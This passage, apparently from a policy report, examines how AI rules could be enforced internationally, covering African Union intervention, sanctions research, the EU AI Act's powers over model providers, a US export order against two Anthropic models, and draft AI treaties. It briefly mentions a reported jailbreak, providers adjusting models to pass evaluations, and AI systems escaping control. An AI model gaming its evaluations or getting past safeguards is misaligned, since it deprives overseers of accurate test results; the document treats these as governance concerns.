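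If governments hold back because of the burden on themselves, they are likely to do nothing even when they know about a violation and milder measures have failed. They are also likely to act more readily against weak opponents. This reluctance is easily confused with a sincere belief that intervening would make things worse. One way to tell the two apart is to look at measures that are easy to take and carry little risk of harm, such as freezing a general's bank account. Fear of starting a war is no reason to withhold those, so the African Union's failure to name anyone under the Burundi sanctions it announced in 2015 points to a lack of will.

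### Eleven situations that met the trigger

An inquiry's finding is stronger than an allegation by a government or campaign group, but it is not a conviction. UN investigators usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a crime occurred, a lower standard than a criminal court applies. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) used that standard, but for genocide it also asked whether the evidence was clear and fully convincing, and whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation.

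The following list includes only situations in which a UN or AU inquiry found at least "reasonable grounds" to believe that a crime named in Article 4(h) had been committed. It leaves out cases such as Côte d'Ivoire, where UN investigators said in 2011 only that some acts might amount to such crimes.

| Situation | Inquiry | Crimes | What the AU did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, Sudan | UN, 2005 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Sent a mission in 2004 with Sudan's consent, later a joint one with the UN |
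| Guinea, massacre of September 2009 | UN, 2009 | Crimes against humanity | Imposed travel bans and asset freezes on the military rulers |
| Libya | UN, 2011 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Sent mediators and opposed foreign military intervention |
| Central African Republic | UN, 2014 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Sent troops with the government's consent |
| South Sudan | AU, 2014 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Backed peace talks and a special court, which the government stalled |
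| Eritrea | UN, 2016 | Crimes against humanity | Sent no mission and imposed no sanctions over these crimes |
| Burundi | UN, 2017 | Crimes against humanity | Had threatened to intervene, then backed down |
| Kasai, Democratic Republic of Congo | UN, 2018 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Sent no mission of its own |
| Mali | UN, 2020 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Had supported an African force in 2013 at the government's request |
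| Tigray, Ethiopia | UN, 2022 | War crimes, crimes against humanity | Led the talks that ended the war |
| Sudan since 2023 | UN, 2024–26 | War crimes, crimes against humanity, indications of genocide | Issued warnings and tried to mediate |

The list overstates how many clear opportunities the leaders had. Several inquiries reported years after the worst violence, and the AU held back its own South Sudan report until October 2015. Some perpetrators were rebels, so a government might have welcomed help against them. But Article 4(h) does not require a finding from an inquiry, and some lawyers think the case for using it was already strong. Perez-Leon-Acevedo applied expert guidelines on the article, drafted after a 2012 conference in Pretoria, and concluded that the AU should have used it in Darfur and Libya.

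#### Sudan since 2023

Late findings cannot explain what happened in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, besieged the city for 18 months. In June 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege. The African Union's Peace and Security Council, meeting as heads of state, cited that resolution and warned of dangerous ethnic repercussions. In September the African Union council's members met in New York during the UN General Assembly and discussed civil-military relations but not Sudan, according to Human Rights Watch's *African Union*.

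RSF fighters took El Fasher in late October 2025 and killed more than 6,000 people in three days, according to UN News' *‘El Obeid must not become the next crime scene’ warn UN investigators* (2026). The UN mission found that nobody had taken effective measures to protect civilians despite the warnings. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) reports that the mission concluded in February 2026 that the RSF had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that its conduct and inferred intent pointed to genocide.

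Accounts of the mission's July 2026 report differ. UN News says the atrocities bear the markers of genocide, whereas the International Center for Transitional Justice's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan’s RSF* (2026) says the investigators found that the RSF had committed genocide. The RSF deny abuses and accuse their opponents of inventing them, according to To Vima's *UN Probe Says RSF Committed Genocide in Sudan*.

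By then RSF forces had encircled another city, El Obeid, and the UN investigators warned that the RSF was using the same tactics there. In the African Union's *Statement of the AU Commission Chairperson On Escalating Violence in Sudan*, the chair called for an immediate ceasefire and accountability, but also reaffirmed Sudan's sovereignty. In August a delegation from the Peace and Security Council visited the head of Sudan's army in Khartoum. *African Union rejects foreign interference, parallel governments in Sudan* (Abdelrheem and Abushamala, 2026) reports, citing a statement by Sudan's ruling council, that the delegation condemned any foreign interference in the country. The delegation probably meant the foreign states accused of arming the RSF, but its language was far from the right to intervene in Article 4(h).

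#### Which explanation fits

The eleven findings show that cases have met the trigger, so a lack of qualifying cases does not explain why the power is rarely used. Deterrence does not explain it in those cases either, although the article may have restrained other governments without anyone knowing.

Easier alternatives explain some of the record. African troops went to Mali and the Central African Republic with the governments' consent, so there was less need to intervene against a government's will. AU mediators helped end the Tigray war in November 2022, though only after two years of fighting. The alternative was much weaker in Darfur, where the AU's mission and the joint mission that replaced it needed the cooperation of a government whose own forces were among the perpetrators. The joint mission ended in December 2020 after 13 years, as Just Security's *From Darfur to Darfur* records,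 and mass killings resumed there in 2023.

Cost fits the remaining cases best. Ethiopia and Sudan have large armies, and the AU has its headquarters in Ethiopia's capital. The AU's first large mission, in Burundi in 2003, lacked airlift and medical evacuation, according to African Arguments' *From Non‑Intervention to Non‑Indifference*, and the same gaps recurred elsewhere. Cost would also explain why African organisations have used force only when they had a request from a recognised leader, a willing neighbour and a weak opponent. But cost does not seem to be the whole explanation, because sanctions on Eritrea would have cost the AU little and it imposed none over the crimes the UN found. Leaders' reluctance to judge one another may better explain the lack of sanctions.

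A rough calculation shows how much the count reveals. Suppose the Assembly had the same chance, p, of using Article 4(h) in each situation, and each decision was independent. The chance of never using it in eleven situations is then

(1 − p)^11

If p were 0.5, the probability of Article 4(h) never being used would be about 1 in 2,000. At p = 0.2 it would be about 9 per cent. The upper limit for p, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 0.24. Leaving out Darfur, Mali and the Central African Republic, where the AU sent or supported troops with consent, raises the limit only to about 0.31. These limits are too precise because the decisions were not independent, since many of the same leaders took part and all of them worried about precedent. Even so, a government planning atrocities has had little reason to fear intervention under Article 4(h).

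### Economic sanctions and threats that worked

Economic sanctions offer a better test of deterrence because governments have threatened and imposed them hundreds of times. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, splitting some by target or goal to make 204. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more out of 16 as a success. A case could therefore count as a success even if the goal was only partly met and sanctions made a modest contribution.

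| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All cases | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Forcing a leading AI power to stop a training run would be closer to the major goals than to freeing a prisoner, so the success rate of about 30 per cent is more relevant. Even that may be too high if the target is a rival. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between countries that had been on cordial terms, but in only 19 per cent between antagonists. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Hufbauer and colleagues note that sanctions often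 fail because giving in would hurt the target more than any economic pressure the other side can apply.

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five, or about 4 per cent of all cases. In his view, direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the other 35, eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury, 1998) found statistical problems that affected the study's policy advice.

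Much of the gap between Hufbauer and colleagues' 34 per cent success rate for sanctions and Pape's 4 per cent comes from different definitions of success. Hufbauer and colleagues count cases where sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape counts only those where sanctions achieved it without force. Pape's measure is more useful for enforcing AI rules against the United States or China, because a coalition could not credibly threaten to back its sanctions with an attack on a nuclear power. The broader measure is more informative when the target is a small host state, or when the coalition also offers chips and technical help.

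Counting only imposed sanctions also misses threats that worked. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than conceding will usually concede when threatened. The governments that end up sanctioned are therefore the ones most determined to resist, and the high failure rate of sanctions against them makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. In 2014, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published TIES, a larger dataset that covers both imposed sanctions and threats, including threats that nobody carried out. It contains 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, in which governments often conceded in response to threats alone.

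This evidence supports the idea that a rarely used power can still be effective, with two reservations. First, many of the TIES cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes because they provide little evidence about more ambitious political goals. Second, a threat works only if the target expects the other side to carry it out. The United States and the European Union have imposed sanctions often enough to make their threats believable, but the AU has no such record.

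### What evaluations of treaties have found

Trager and colleagues supported trade-based enforcement by citing a treaty review that covers far more than trade, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The review found 224 studies, from a search of 24,096 records, that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Its meta-analysis combined the 82 higher-quality studies, using 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

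The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade volumes to child labour. To compare them, the reviewers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high z-statistic means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but not that the effect is large.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by team members Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, while environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no measurable effect overall. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them. That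 would explain why signing does little good, but it also means that governments with already bad records may have been more likely to sign.

The reviewers then compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: ways to complain, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

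That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, while none of the other 28 treaties did. If that count is right, the finding about enforcement outside trade rests on two environmental treaties, and the review contains no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism. An AI safety treaty might well need penalties, but these studies cannot show that penalties would make it work.

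The result for oversight is also weaker evidence against inspections than it looks. Negotiators tend to demand inspectors where they expect cheating, so treaties with strong oversight may face harder problems to begin with. Still, the result does not support the hope that an AI inspectorate would change behaviour just by reporting its findings.

Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries also did better, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms when more governments have to agree. This fits Trager and colleagues' suggestion that a few major players could start an AI scheme and admit others later.

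### Why states break treaties

Penalties matter less if governments seldom break treaties on purpose. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that they seldom do, because governments join treaties that serve their interests, rethinking every commitment takes time and effort, and officials feel obliged to keep promises. States usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or change takes longer than the treaty allowed. The paper recommends clarifying the rules, sharing information, settling disputes and helping governments that are struggling. It considers sanctions too costly and too hard to organise to be the main way to secure compliance.

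George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but thought this was because most treaties require little. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A state gains little by cheating on a shallow treaty, but it gains more as the treaty becomes deeper, so the penalty has to grow too. They pointed to world trade, where deeper commitments had come with stronger enforcement.

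The deterrence condition, d × v × c × S > G, shows how the two accounts fit together. In a shallow treaty, the gain from cheating (G) is close to zero, so states comply even if nobody would punish them. If a stricter limit raised G from 1 to 20, an expected penalty of 5 would no longer deter cheating. But the condition assumes that a state can comply if it chooses to. A government without trained inspectors may break its promise however large the penalty, and Chayes and Chayes explain such cases better.

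Observers can rarely measure depth directly, because they cannot see what a state would have done without the treaty. Political scientists have debated this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain currency payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule mostly kept it. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that these were largely governments that would have behaved that way anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's statistical method and replied that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and then hold them to it. If they are right, neither a high compliance rate nor the fact that willing states join first is enough to show whether a treaty changed what states did.

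International experience suggests that some countries fail to comply because they lack capacity and others because they lack the will. Many poorer countries lack the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, though their governments have little to gain by breaking it. Iraq, North Korea and Syria deliberately hid weapons programmes, and technical assistance would not have stopped them. Russia stopped making CFCs under both aid and export limits, which fits both explanations.

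An imaginary AI treaty with three duties shows what each side would predict:

- **Publish a safety policy.** Leading developers already do this, so both sides would expect high compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would add that it proved nothing about the treaty.
- **Test every frontier model before release.** Chayes and Chayes would expect breaches from vague definitions of a frontier model and from regulators without enough technical staff. Their opponents would expect developers to test but to choose easy tests, especially when a rival was about to release a model.
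- **Stop training above an agreed level of capability.** Chayes and Chayes would expect states that accepted such a limit mostly to keep it, because they would have accepted it only if it suited them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect cheating, or a limit set so high that it stopped nobody, unless the treaty came with heavy penalties.

The case for penalties is stronger for the limit. A government's interests could change after it signed if its developers came close to a decisive advantage, and its rivals' restraint would make a secret project more valuable. Clear rules and shared information would still help by reducing the fear that others were already cheating. That fear alone might lead a cautious government to start its own project.

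## The European Union's powers over AI developers

The European Union can question, investigate and fine AI developers based anywhere in the world, without going through their host states. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to use them against the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. A host state can act faster, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the company's most powerful models.

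### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video, though this is only a rough test. A model's provider is the company that puts it on the market. Every provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

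Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach that threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, as it explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

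Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, sets out what these providers must do:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

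The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, adds some detail, but each developer must still define which risks it considers acceptable and justify the choice. The news site Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. If the Commission accuses a developer of accepting too much risk, they will probably argue about the standard as well as the evidence.

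Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### How the Act reaches a company with no European office

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, for payment or free of charge. A developer in California that has no staff in Europe but sells access to a bank in Madrid is therefore a provider. The duties also apply if a developer builds the model into a product or, according to European Commission guidance, uses it only for internal processes that are essential to a service for others.

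Under Article 54, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission why. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk.

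This arrangement resembles the safety rules that countries apply to foreign airlines, since the developer accepts it as a condition of doing business. It leaves a gap, because a developer can keep a dangerous model out of Europe. In April 2026 the Commission was discussing Anthropic's cybersecurity models with the company although they were not yet available in the Union, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. The Commission's spokesman pointed to Anthropic's commitments under the code of practice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the Union still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos. At that stage the Commission's access depended on the companies' goodwill.

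### From a question to a recall

National regulators enforce most of the Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. No member state can veto its decisions, so a government that wanted to protect a national champion such as Mistral would have to persuade the Commission or go to court.

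Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the panel. It must consult a board of member-state representatives but does not need the board's approval. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the tests.

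The Commission can demand broad access to a model, and its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which dangers they are testing for and adjust the model to pass.

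Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with its basic duties, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the provider restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

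The clause on steps to comply oddly mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before it can order the developer to reduce such a risk, or else rely on its power to restrict sales. It can still fine a developer directly for breaching Article 55.

An evaluation takes time, so the procedural rules also provide for interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This could be its most useful power in an emergency, but its legal basis is uncertain. The power is in the Commission's own implementing rules, and Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention it. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures, and a developer could argue in court that a temporary ban is more than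 a procedure.

### Fines and court review

*Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly, disobeys a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation.

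For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

which is 40 times the €15 million alternative. The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, above €9 billion. It adds that the Union's laws on online platforms and data protection allow higher percentages, 6 and 4 per cent respectively.

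Turnover is a poor guide to the danger a company poses. A new laboratory might spend €1 billion on training a model before it has any customers, and its maximum fine would be €15 million. Fines are also based on the previous year's turnover, which benefits fast-growing developers. If a developer's turnover rose from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, its maximum fine of €600 million would be only 1 per cent of current turnover.

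The deterrence condition offers a rough test of whether such a fine is large enough. Suppose the developer with a €20 billion turnover expects to gain €200 million by releasing a model early without proper tests. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of a decision to fine is 0.5 and the chance of collecting the money is 0.9, the expected cost of a maximum fine is €216 million, barely more than the gain. A fine of half the maximum would have an expected cost of only €108 million, so skipping the tests would be profitable. Losing access to the European market might cost the developer much more. If a fifth of its sales were European, exclusion would put €4 billion of annual sales at risk, although a recall of one model would affect only part of that.

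Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the evidence, but some confidential documents may be read only by its outside lawyers and experts. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An information request or another investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

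The Union's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is an important check because the Commission investigates, brings and decides the case. Court review can be slow. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion under competition law, and the Union's General Court annulled the fine in 2022. But a challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a developer barred from selling a model would have to ask the court for a temporary order to keep selling it during the case.

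### What the Commission has done with its powers

Before the new powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on hacking incidents involving their models, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July. The Commission also opened a channel for companies to complain about the providers of models they build on (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

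The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Andreas Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

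Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and some of its recipients make the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak, citing a Commission spokesman, gives more than 30 as the total number of companies that received requests, and says they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them, but Arab48 reports that some were Chinese.

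It is unclear how firmly the law obliged them to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the Union, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 101 makes no such exception for requests sent to model providers under Article 91, so ignoring the letters would have been risky.

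In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Union had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48. No formal evaluation, recall order or fine appears to have followed by early December 2026, although the Commission could start an evaluation without announcing it. Four months is too short to conclude much from this. A request for information is also the easiest step, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission would remove a popular model from the market.

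The Commission's record under other laws is better evidence of its political will. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened trade measures in response. In December it fined the social network X €120 million. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind that fine, from entering the country. The Commission has been willing to penalise American companies at the risk of US retaliation, though neither fine forced a widely used product off the market.

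The European Union's task is in one way easier than regulating a domestic industry. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so fining them threatens few European jobs. But a recall would interrupt work at European companies that use their models. The Union has also shown concern about the burden of its AI rules. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but left the start of the powers over general-purpose models at August 2026.

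### What the Union cannot do

The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. Even in Europe, Articles 91 to 93 do not give its staff a right to enter a model provider's premises, whereas competition law lets them search offices. Remote access partly makes up for this. An evaluator in Brussels can test a model on an American server because the company, under threat of a fine, opens the connection. But evaluators see only what the company connects them to, so they could miss a second model that it never declared.

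The Commission cannot stop a training run abroad. Article 55 requires developers to consider risks from a model's development, but the duty depends on a link to the European market. It would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model, used it only in its own research laboratories and never offered it or a service based on it in Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

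A recall works best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

To collect a fine, the Commission also needs access to the developer's money. Courts in every member state must enforce Commission fines, so the Commission can collect from European bank accounts or from payments by European customers. But an American court would normally refuse to collect a penalty for a foreign government.

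### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign users from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign users inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Late that day, the company disabled both models for all users (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Anthropic described the order as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an export that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has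 often done this for chips bound for China, but Just Security considers the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

The letter that lifted the restrictions supports this reading. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter also mentioned "deemed exports", which in American export law means giving a foreigner access to controlled technology within the United States. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

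RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon to the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that the White House feared China would gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

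| | The Commission under the AI Act | The American order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Models on the European market | Access by foreign nationals anywhere |
| Published grounds | The Act sets them out | None |
| Right to reply | At least 21 days before a fine | None publicly known |
| Time to take effect | Probably months, less for interim measures | The same day |
| Court review | Full review of fines | Narrow |

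The American episode lasted 18 days, less than the minimum time the Commission must allow for a reply to its preliminary findings. The United States can also threaten heavier penalties under export law, including up to 20 years in prison for a deliberate violation. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under export law from most of the usual court review of government action. Anthropic's managers are within reach of American police, so they had little choice but to comply at once.

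The government acted quickly, but nobody outside it could check whether the danger justified cutting off customers around the world, or why the order applied only to Anthropic. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling the company out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. The order's reported aim was to protect American security, and its terms would have let American citizens keep using the models, so it did not enforce a safety standard in the ordinary sense. A host state can stop its own developer within hours, but other countries cannot rely on it to do so for their sake.

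The order also exposes a weakness in the Commission's powers. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 during those 18 days, Anthropic would have been forbidden to admit most of its evaluators because they would have been foreign nationals. The company would have had to break American law or risk a European fine. It would almost certainly have obeyed American law, and it could have told the Commission that its failure to cooperate was neither intentional nor negligent.

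### Why the model is hard to copy worldwide

The Commission's power over companies depends on a legal system that took decades to build. An EU regulation is law in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. National courts enforce the Commission's fines without reopening the case, and they must follow the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law. A government that defied this system would risk losing benefits of membership, including its companies' access to a market of about 450 million people.

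A worldwide AI authority would have no institutions like the EU's to build on. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and if a state ignores a judgment, the other side can appeal only to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The United States and China would each have to let foreign officials fine their leading companies and accept foreign judges' rulings as final, without getting anything comparable to the EU's single market in return.

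The law of the sea treaty offers a partial precedent. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's territory, can fine a mining company or end its contract. A special chamber of judges hears disputes, and states that have joined the treaty must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court. Governments have therefore agreed to such a system on a global scale, at least on paper. But a mining company needs a contract from the Authority because no state owns the seabed, whereas an AI developer needs only chips, electricity and its host state's permission. The United States never joined the treaty, and the penalties have not yet been tested in commercial mining.

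Copying the Union's institutions does not guarantee the same results. The Andean Community in South America modelled its court on the European one, but the great majority of the Andean court's rulings concern patents and trademarks. The European system has been extended more successfully to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the single market without joining the Union and apply much of its law under their own supervisory authority and court. They accepted this because they wanted access to the market, an incentive that would be much weaker for the United States or China.

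Individual countries can copy the AI Act's rules more easily than its power to enforce them. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but its highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a small market threatened €600 million fines, developers might stop serving it. Several such countries could pass the same law, share evaluations and promise to restrict a model together. They would not need a common court, but each government would still have to keep its promise when the United States objected.

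European rules may also spread without other governments copying them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter of the code of practice may shape what the world expects of frontier developers. If a developer tests a model for help with biological weapons to comply with EU rules, the results also apply to the same model when it is sold in India or Brazil. But the developer can apply other measures, such as blocking certain requests, only to European users. Customers elsewhere would then benefit from the tests but not necessarily from the safeguards, and the Commission could do nothing about the difference.

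## Draft AI treaties and how they would be enforced

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties. Researchers have drafted much tougher agreements. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its draft would ban large training runs worldwide and let member states destroy the AI hardware of a country that defied the ban.

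### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have the risks assessed and must consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights. The European Union and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, joined the Council's 46 members in the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China did not take part in the negotiations.

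The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the Union is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The Council of Europe counted 21 signatories when Albania signed a month later. At that point, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database still listed no date for the convention to enter into force for the Union.

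Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot inspect a developer, fine anyone or suspend a member. Parties must settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

Governments may also choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to national security work. A government could therefore comply fully with the treaty while a developer on its territory trained a dangerous model.

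### How the tougher proposals differ

MIRI's staff have published two versions of their treaty, with nearly the same limits on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition and make its main decisions together. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a new international agency would carry out the treaty, with voting rules closer to those of existing organisations.

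*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on the judgement of national AI safety institutes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

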